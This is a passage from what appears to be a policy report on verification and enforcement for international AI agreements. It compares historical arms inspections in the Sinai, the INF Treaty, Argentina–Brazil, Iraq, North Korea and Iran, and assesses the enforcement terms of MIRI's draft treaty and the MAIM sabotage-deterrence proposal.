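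None of these studies isolates the effect of agreed verification. Early and Gartzke studied monitoring without consent, and the research on nonaggression pacts covers promises that mostly go unverified. Fortna came closest, because she tested individual parts of ceasefire agreements as well as their overall strength. But besides collecting information, peacekeepers stand between the armies and can call on outside powers, so their effect is larger than that of the information alone.

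Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of inspectors by subtracting one study's result from another's, because the studies cover different states and periods and define conflict differently. A proper test would compare rivals that had accepted the same limit, some with inspectors and some without, but there are far too few arms treaties for that. If inspectors cut the chance of conflict from 20 to 10 per cent, a researcher would need about 200 treaties of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 of each, the expected result is four conflicts without inspectors and two with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

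Even a large sample of treaties would have another selection problem. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states accept inspectors mainly where inspections reveal little that would help in a war. Treaties with inspectors would then be safer partly because of the technology they cover, and a researcher comparing reactors with motor vehicles could easily attribute the difference to the inspectors.

### From armies to AI companies

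Some of this evidence should carry over to AI fairly well, because governments facing a dangerous rival still have to guess at its intentions and can still mistake an accident for an attack. Fortna's findings about managing accidents do not depend on the kind of weapon, so they are probably the safest to apply to AI.

The usual measures of arms races work poorly for AI. Researchers detect arms races in annual figures for army size and military spending, but private companies pay for most advanced AI development, so military budgets would not include it. An eight-month race might also appear in yearly data as a single point. Satellite monitoring is similarly limited because it cannot detect improvements in algorithms.

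Military technology has also tended to spread slowly, which gives states time to adjust, whereas a stolen or published AI model can spread in a day. Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *To compete or strategically retreat*, found that the combination of surveillance and precision weapons spread slowly after the 1991 Gulf War showed its value, although many theorists would have expected other countries to copy it quickly. They explain who adopted it partly by the threats each state faced.

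The outcomes are also a poor match. These researchers mostly counted wars, deaths and open military disputes, and their datasets would probably not include covert sabotage of an AI project. An agreement could reduce such sabotage or provoke more of it without changing their counts.

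## Arms inspections in past crises

Histories of single crises can include details that the datasets leave out, such as sabotage, private doubts and the exact order of events. In three well-documented cases, relations between rivals were improving while monitors or inspectors were at work: the Sinai desert from the mid-1970s, the US–Soviet missile treaty of 1987, and the nuclear inspection agency that Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991. In three others, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, inspections came before an attack or the threat of one. Because these six cases are famous for how they ended, they cannot show how often inspection works, but they can help explain why it did or did not work.

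### Egypt and Israel in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel fought in the Sinai in 1967 and again in 1973. In September 1975, Israel agreed to withdraw from the Giddi and Mitla passes, which armies need in order to cross the desert, on condition that a third party monitor them. The United States set up the Sinai Field Mission to do this. Both governments had asked for it, according to JTA's *U.S. Sinai Field Mission Moves to New Sinai Location*. McManaway, an American official who organized the mission, recalled in an interview for ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that both sides wanted Americans between them.

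In the Sinai, the US mission's civilians watched the passes with sensors, while UN troops patrolled the buffer zone and American aircraft flew over it. Neither the Egyptian nor the Israeli army had to open its bases, so the monitoring exposed little that an attacker could use. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), an audit for the US Congress, found that the system met the conditions Congress had approved.

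False alarms were manageable. Nine months into the mission, an official told Dial Torgerson (*Camels not deterred by surveillance*) that the sensors were picking up the hoofbeats of Bedouin camels. The operators could check what had set off a sensor, and they learned to tell important signals from trivial ones. They found only minor violations. The mission's supervisors, who were not neutral, told Torgerson that it effectively prevented wars like those of 1967 and 1973.

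How much a violation mattered still depended on politics. When Egypt broke the agreement in the summer of 1976, Israel's defence ministry played it down. Political sources took the breach more seriously, according to JTA's *Egyptian Violations of Sinai Accord Viewed as Technical Ones*, because President Anwar Sadat had just said that Israel should be taught another lesson.

An earlier failure nearby suggests that the mission depended on cooperation from both sides. UN observers had investigated incidents between Israel and Syria for years through a joint commission that worked only when both governments cooperated. Dorn (2011) reports in *Keeping Watch* that by October 1966 the commission had 35,500 unsettled complaints from Israel and 30,600 from Syria. The two governments were not using these reports of violations to settle anything, and war began the following June.

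Monitoring in the Sinai began before Sadat visited Jerusalem in 1977 and before Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty in 1979. But Egypt had already begun moving away from the Soviet Union and towards the United States, which also gave both countries a great deal of aid. The monitors did not cause the peace, but without them Israel would probably have held the passes for longer, and the two armies would have stayed closer together.

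### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had wanted on-site inspections for decades, but the Soviet Union accepted them only under Mikhail Gorbachev, as the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* notes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, by July 1987 Soviet negotiators had agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors check missile stocks and watch the missiles being destroyed.

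Both states were inspected on equal terms under detailed rules. According to a Soviet description on the Federation of American Scientists website, inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. Their hosts then had nine hours to take them there, and the inspectors could stay for up to 24 hours. A permanent American team watched the Votkinsk factory, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so the Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 was leaving the factory inside one, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Utah.

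The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team that watched the Soviets destroy their first missile under the treaty. The Soviets gave his inspectors complete access to the missiles, and when a rainstorm interrupted the measurements, several inspectors sheltered inside a missile canister. The Soviets destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

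Two disputes arose under the treaty in March 1990. The Soviets moved missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans could X-ray them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to use a new scanner. East Germany also disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned Soviet type that Moscow had supplied before the treaty and had not mentioned in the negotiations. Inspectors had missed them because they could visit only sites on an agreed list. Washington complained about both but continued the inspections. By then the Soviet Union was giving up control of its Eastern European allies, and few people in Washington expected it to attack.

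Gorbachev's change of policy therefore explains both much of the calm and his acceptance of inspectors. But inspections also helped, because the US Senate would have been very unlikely to approve the treaty without them. The treaty removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Soviet leaders had feared that these missiles could hit command posts within about ten minutes, which gave them a reason to fire early in a crisis.

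The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organization, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019. The dispute concerned a missile from a different manufacturer, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have seen it. The United States did not attack Russia over the missile, but nuclear deterrence is an obvious reason for that, whether or not the treaty also contributed.

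### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear plants outside international inspection, and each kept open the option of building what it called peaceful nuclear explosives. Technicians from the two programmes had begun exchanging information before the countries' military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1985, after both countries had returned to democracy, they declared that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* traces how these contacts led to the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991.

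In 1986, before there were any inspectors, a Brazilian newspaper reported that the armed forces had drilled deep shafts at a remote base. Brazil quickly told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that President José Sarney later credited his relationship with Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, with averting a bigger crisis. But the air force had dug the main shaft for a possible nuclear test, and a later Brazilian president closed it in front of television cameras in 1990. Trust between the leaders had kept the peace partly because Argentina accepted a false explanation. An inspector who discovered the truth in 1986 might have caused the crisis that Sarney believed they had avoided.

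*The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) explains that the two governments objected to a regional treaty that let other members demand special inspections, because they thought such demands might cause conflicts. They also insisted on keeping the right to use nuclear propulsion for submarines. Under their own system, Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that this makes inspection more effective, because inspectors have an interest in keeping their neighbour from getting the bomb. In 2004, Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from international inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides reached a compromise.

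The same article credits the inspection agreements with an important change in the political climate between Argentina and Brazil and a tenfold increase in economic cooperation. The economic claim is hard to believe, since the two countries also founded a regional trade bloc, Mercosur, in 1991. The political change had mostly happened before the agreements. The two countries had not fought each other since 1852, and had settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979.

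Mutual inspection probably did more to make the improvement last. Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* describes relations after the return to democracy as still far from simple. Without inspectors, a later government could have restarted secret work, and its neighbour would have had only another president's word to go on. War between the two countries would have been a much less likely result.

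### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had little choice about inspection. After an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme, and economic sanctions would continue until it did. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled most of the work, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, handled the nuclear part. Inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere without warning and to remove documents.

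After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered weapons programmes that Iraq had hidden. The IAEA had visited Iraq regularly before the war but missed a very large secret effort to enrich uranium, because it had looked only at the sites Iraq declared. In June 1991, inspectors came upon trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Three months later, Iraqi forces kept an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to give back documents about the nuclear bomb programme. UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, and it revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

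Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, with poor records and no inspectors watching. It later told the truth about this but could not prove it. Inspectors could compare what they had seen destroyed with what Iraq had once made or bought, but they could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed the remaining weapons or was hiding them. Because Iraq had lied for years, it was easy to believe that it was hiding them.

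On 15 December 1998, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Iraq let UN weapons inspectors return in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. By March 2003, the new inspectorate, led by Hans Blix, had carried out more than 700 inspections. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and was having them destroyed, but it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that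 Iraq had no chemical or biological stockpiles left.

Without inspections after 1991, Iraq could probably have rebuilt its nuclear programme, though sanctions would have slowed the work. The inspectors therefore disarmed Iraq, but they did not convince Iraq's enemies of this.

### Espionage through inspection

UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. In 1996, its inspectors began intercepting the communications of Iraqi security services to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. This was spying, but it served the purpose of the inspections. The United States took over much of the operation in 1998.

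In March 1999, Barton Gellman of *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications, and the Americans had not told UNSCOM's leaders about them.

The security services that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who learned how they moved documents between buildings also learned something about how to find him. William Arkin, a military analyst, examined the list of 100 targets for the 1998 bombing and counted 49 connected with the regime itself, including palaces and the secret police, but only 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. It is uncertain how much of that list came from inspections, but Iraq had good reason to suspect that some of it did.

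Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, long before these operations, so espionage cannot explain all of its obstruction. But the espionage gave Iraq a true reason to cite when it objected to inspectors. It also damaged UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced in December 1999 with a body whose staff worked for the UN rather than on loan from governments.

AI inspections would face the same danger, and more of the equipment would be electronic. A camera that sends pictures out of a data centre needs a transmitter, and the inspected state would have to make sure the camera transmitted nothing else. If that state built the camera itself, the other side would distrust it instead, as with the on-chip devices that Aarne and Petrie discuss.

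### North Korea, 1992–1994

North Korea consented to inspections by signing an agreement with the IAEA in January 1992, soon after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea and cancelled that year's large military exercise there. In May, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs, in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors tested North Korea's account with chemistry. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so there is roughly 5 per cent as much americium as plutonium-241 after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A single operation should have given a single date, but the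 samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore lied about its history and might have hidden enough plutonium for a bomb or two.

In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea was storing waste from this work. The agency had shown its governing board American satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil had expected much the same trouble from special inspections requested by other states.

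North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993. The dispute became more dangerous a year later, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select the ones that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made before. The rods also contained enough plutonium for about five more bombs. The United States sought sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, and the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb the reactor site. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer from North Korea to freeze its nuclear programme.

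The United States and North Korea signed a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and in return the United States promised fuel oil and help with two power reactors. The deal put off for years the inspection that had started the crisis. In effect, the United States gave up learning how much plutonium North Korea had already made, at least for a time, in order to stop it from making more.

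Accurate inspection had brought the United States and North Korea close to war. But without it, North Korea might have gone on separating plutonium through the 1990s. American satellites had already spotted its large new plant, so a confrontation could still have come later, with a better-armed North Korea. The freeze on plutonium lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

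### Iran since 2015

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit was on uranium enrichment, which could not exceed 3.67 per cent, whereas a bomb needs about 90 per cent. *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the United States left the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying. The association campaigns for arms control, but the IAEA's reports at the time support this claim.

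Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later removed the monitoring equipment that the agreement required. By May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges and its stocks of enriched uranium. Inspectors who returned could therefore count the centrifuges in front of them but could not be sure how many others Iran had built since the equipment was removed.

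The timing of known covert attacks on Iran's nuclear programme is roughly what one would expect if a working agreement discouraged sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges, and the killings of several Iranian scientists came before the 2015 agreement. Explosions at the Natanz enrichment site and the killing of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh came in 2020 and 2021, after the United States had left the agreement. While the United States was still a party, the best-known operation was Israel's theft of Iranian nuclear documents in January 2018. This pattern is only suggestive, because some operations must still be secret and other things changed in those years.

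On 31 May 2025, the IAEA reported on its long investigation of undeclared sites in Iran. It found clear evidence that Iran had violated its inspection obligations but none of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Three of the sites had belonged to a programme that ended in the early 2000s. On 12 June, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance (UN Geneva, 2025).

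Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It notified the IAEA on the day of the vote, and inspectors arranged to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran that day, so the visit never took place, as Fakti's *IAEA warns about Iran* reports. The United States joined the bombing nine days later, striking nuclear sites. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new plant was.

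The attacks left the world knowing less about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, for June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June. Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections but cancelled it in November, after the agency's board passed another critical resolution (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

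Diplomacy resumed in February 2026. Iran's foreign minister met the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, on 16 February, the day before a second round of talks with the United States, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran meets UN nuclear watchdog in Geneva ahead of US talks* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. A memorandum in June was supposed to halt the war and start 60 days of nuclear talks, but the parties disagreed about what it said on inspectors. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. Two days later, Grossi said the memorandum gave them access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

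On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. China and Russia, which can both veto council action, opposed the move. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November, the only site inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of military use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

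Iran's stated reason for refusing inspections is the transparency–security trade-off. In a November note to the IAEA, published by the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, it argued that the United States sits on the agency's board and will inevitably learn what inspectors learn, and that nothing firmly guarantees this information will not guide the next attack. The argument is convenient for a state that may have uranium to hide, but it is also reasonable, since the United States and Israel have bombed inspected sites twice.

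The threat remained in December. President Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Three days later, he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

If the United States had stayed in the 2015 agreement, Iran would probably not have built up so much highly enriched uranium, at least while the main limits lasted, and an attack would have been harder to justify. But Israel had opposed the agreement from the start and might have attacked anyway. Without any inspections, the decision to attack would have rested on intelligence alone, and an attack might have come years earlier.

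### Did inspectors' findings lead to force?

Inspections can precede an attack in three ways. Inspectors may reveal a violation, and a rival may attack in response. They may fail to settle whether there is a violation, and a rival may attack because of the doubt. Or leaders may have decided on force for other reasons and pay little attention to what inspectors report. Asking whether a different report would have changed the decision helps distinguish the third case from the first two.

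| Episode | What inspectors had reported | Most likely role of their findings |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993–94 | A false declaration, then the loss of evidence in the fuel rods | Revealed a violation and left doubt about its size |
| Iraq, December 1998 | Incomplete cooperation | Left doubt, which suited governments that also wanted to weaken the regime |
| Iraq, March 2003 | No banned stockpiles found, with questions still open | Had little effect on the decision, though doubt helped to justify it |
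| Iran, June 2025 | Old violations and large gaps in current knowledge | Supported a case for an attack already in preparation |
| Iran, February 2026 | No access to the bombed sites | Left doubt, but the attackers did not wait for talks that might have reduced it |

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspection caused a crisis. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993 because its samples did not match North Korea's declaration. But it was North Korea's decision to unload its reactor that prompted the final threat of force, and anyone could recognize that step as dangerous regardless of what the samples had shown.

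The invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of leaders acting regardless of inspections, since the American government went ahead even as the inspectors' reports were becoming more favourable to Iraq. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that peaceful options had not been exhausted and that military action was not a last resort. Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state attacks without proof because it fears a hidden programme, partly fits this case, but it assumes that the attacker would welcome proof that no programme exists. American leaders had reasons for wanting Saddam gone that no inspection could have removed. Regime change had been official American policy since 1998, which also gave Saddam less reason to think that full compliance would save him.

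The attack on Iran in June 2025 is harder to classify. The board's vote came one day before the bombing, but an attack on that scale takes longer than a day to organize, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from a channel run by Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, complains that IAEA warnings preceded both attacks and that the attackers used them as a justification. The complaint may be partly right about the justification, but that does not mean the warnings caused the attacks. A favourable report might have made it harder for the United States to join in, but it probably would not have stopped Israel, which attacked less than a day before it could have learned what inspectors would see at Isfahan.

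There was doubt in every case except possibly the earliest stage of the North Korean crisis, and often poor inspection was not the cause. Iraq had destroyed its records, North Korea had mixed up its fuel rods, and Iran had removed cameras after the United States stopped keeping its side of the agreement. Something similar could easily happen with AI if a company deleted the records of a training run to save space, because inspectors might then never learn what the run had been for.

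### What consent changed

Of the six cases, inspectors in Iraq had the widest powers and found the most, but they also met the most obstruction. Inspectors in the Sinai and at Votkinsk had much narrower powers and worked for years with few serious disputes. Those inspections were agreed and Iraq's were imposed, but Iraq also had far more to hide, so consent may not explain the difference. Inspections might have gone no better in Iraq if Saddam had agreed to them, and imposed inspections might have gone much better in a state with nothing to hide.

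Iraq therefore tests only part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim, which concerns limited, agreed checks. But it gives reason to worry about agreements made under threat. A state that signs under threat may let inspectors in without accepting that they should succeed, and its rivals may then interpret every delay as proof of guilt.

A government's consent to inspection can also weaken over time. North Korea agreed to inspection before it realized how much the inspectors could learn from a few samples, and changed its mind when they asked for more. Iran's consent depended on sanctions relief, which the United States withdrew. In the Sinai, by contrast, both governments continued to find the arrangement useful. The observer force that took over there in 1982 still relies on the commitment of the two countries, which INSS's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* calls its "owners".

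It also matters which states join an agreement. Israel never joined the 2015 agreement, and the United States left it seven years before bombing Iran. No state in the six cases attacked a rival while both were parties to a specific arms agreement with working inspections. This lends some support to the claim about agreed checks, but the same pattern would appear if states that want to keep the option of attacking leave such agreements or never join them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would at least include the two states with the most to fear from each other, but it would not reassure a third nuclear power, such as Russia, that feared what either was building.

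## Enforcement when a violation is found

When inspectors report a violation, the other parties could resume their own AI development, impose economic sanctions, deny the violator chips, sabotage its data centres or attack them with armed force. Some responses work faster than others, and some do far more damage if the report is wrong.

### Five ways to respond

The table gives rough judgements about each response, with chip denial split into its two forms.

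| Response | How soon it could affect a breakout | Can a state undo it after a false alarm? | Main route to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | Only if both sides agree to stop again | A new race |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Mostly | Retaliation or desperation |
| Withholding new chips | Months to years | Mostly | Retaliation or desperation |
| Switching off existing chips | Minutes to hours | Yes, except for the disruption | The victim thinks an attack has begun |
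| Sabotage | Days to months | No | The victim discovers it and retaliates |
| Armed force | Hours | No | Immediate retaliation |

Resuming development is the least provocative response, but as Gan's restart threat shows, it works only while there is still time to catch up.

Sanctions usually leave more time for talks, but they can also lead to war. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan's leaders had other motives for war, but they could also see their fuel running out, and they attacked in December. More often, sanctions are too weak. North Korea, for example, has kept its nuclear weapons despite two decades of sanctions.

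Withholding new chips hurts most if the violator depends on foreign suppliers. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has much less left to withhold. An agreement could restore this threat by allowing sales for as long as China complies. But if China cheated, it could use the imported chips to catch up faster.

Switching off chips that a rival already owns would be much quicker and would destroy nothing. But a government whose data centres shut down during a crisis might well assume an attack was beginning, especially if its armed forces used the same chips.

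### What two draft agreements would allow

The most detailed enforcement terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, released in January 2025. Parties would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000) in a monitored facility.

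*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly identical enforcement terms. No government has adopted either text, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

| Measure | Against whom | Evidence required | Who decides |
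|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Another party | Any concern, even about an ambiguous situation | Any party |
| Challenge inspection | The state where a suspected site is | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The agreement's Executive Council, by consensus (Scher and colleagues) or by majority (If Anyone Builds It) |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions | A party that has broken the agreement | A finding of violation | The Executive Council |
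| Sabotage, seizure of chips, military attack | Any state or other actor, whether a party or not | "Credible evidence" that it is violating the agreement to build superintelligence, or is about to | Any single party |

A dispute would normally begin with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser was not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved the inspection, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other parties could search anyone who left. If the council decided at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no party would have to accept more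 than 20 such inspections a year.

Both drafts call sabotage, seizure and attack "Protective Actions" and require them to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. It must publicly identify its targets and explain what would make it stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

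Under both drafts, a government needs more agreement from others to inspect a site than to bomb it. The problem is worst in the MIRI draft, where the council initially consists of the United States and China and approves inspections by consensus. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre, but not an American strike on it. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve inspections, so no single member has a veto. One party could still attack without asking the council.

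The same draft also makes an attempt to build superintelligence easier to prove, because it counts any unauthorized AI development above its training limits as such an attempt. If a company trained an oversized translation system without permission, other states would have the evidence they needed under the draft to attack, although the attack would still have to be proportionate.

### Whether these terms are still limited

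Protective Actions are limited in purpose, targets and duration, but not in means. They include military attack, and the state that wants to attack judges whether its own evidence is credible. The American and British governments called their evidence about Iraq credible in 2003. States must try sanctions first except in emergencies, and a government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence will call that an emergency.

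States outside the agreement never consented to Protective Actions but could still be attacked under them. If the United States and China bombed a data centre in Russia, and Russia was not a party, their promise not to retaliate against each other would not bind Russia. Even between parties, the promise is hard to believe, because a government would decide how to respond only after it had been attacked.

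Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim about escalation could therefore apply to the inspections and sanctions in these drafts, but not to Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues reasonably defend writing the use of force into the treaty. States can already attack a project that frightens them, whatever the treaty provides, so an explicit clause makes the danger clearer to a would-be violator and lets the parties set conditions for an attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had no such clause, but that did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack. However, governments also use legal wording to justify what they already want to do. In 1998 and 2003, the United States and Britain argued that existing Security Council resolutions authorized them to attack Iraq.

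Scher and colleagues also present their precedents as more encouraging than they are. The precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 bombing of Iran, and inspectors lost most of their access in both countries afterwards. Under the agreement they propose, an attack should end once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. But the attacked state would probably expel the inspectors, and then nobody could verify that.

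Another clause worsens the transparency–security trade-off. It would require the coalition's technical body to pass everything it learned, including inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China. This should make both governments more confident in the findings. But it would also give detailed information about data centres to the two states most able to attack them, and the agreement specifies when they may carry out such attacks.

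### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on sabotage without waiting for a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence has reason to disable the project before it is finished, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so it has little reason to make one. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

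The attacks would become more severe in steps:

- **Espionage.** Spies read the messages of a rival's AI developers and break into their phones, to find out how far the project has got and what to target.
- **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders tamper with training data, corrupt the model or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs badly.
- **Open cyberattack.** The attacker deletes code, or disables a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it, and accepts that the victim will notice.
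- **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power plants.
- **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny. They also doubt that a state could protect its AI project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

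*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that the powers have to work to keep it stable. It recommends that each power make clear which attacks it would consider and in what order, so that its rival does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that the powers build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

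States should also open their data centres to some inspection. A state that relies on spies alone might sabotage a site that only runs consumer services, so the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand access and the other a reason to grant it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect the sites. An AI could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden model, which a human inspector could hardly do without learning other secrets. They also mention joint off-switches, which would make some sabotage unnecessary.

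MAIM and the MIRI agreement therefore both combine inspections with the threat of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would not trust a treaty without that threat, because they expect states would break it. But MAIM has no agreed limit, so an inspector can report that a site holds 50,000 chips but cannot certify compliance, and the rival still has to decide whether that is too many. A state that accepts inspectors to avoid sabotage has also consented under threat, much as Iraq did.

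Covert sabotage may also go unnoticed, because training runs often go wrong and a developer may blame its own engineers. This makes retaliation less likely, but it also removes the deterrent. To restore it, the attacker would have to reveal what it had done, which would give the victim a reason to retaliate.

### Objections to MAIM

Deterrence by sabotage depends on knowing what to sabotage and when. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons governments may not know this.

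Spies would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less equipment than they expected. A breakthrough could also come and go before anyone confirmed it. The United States alone has at least a dozen frontier developers, some with several sites, so spies have a lot to cover. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal the method too.

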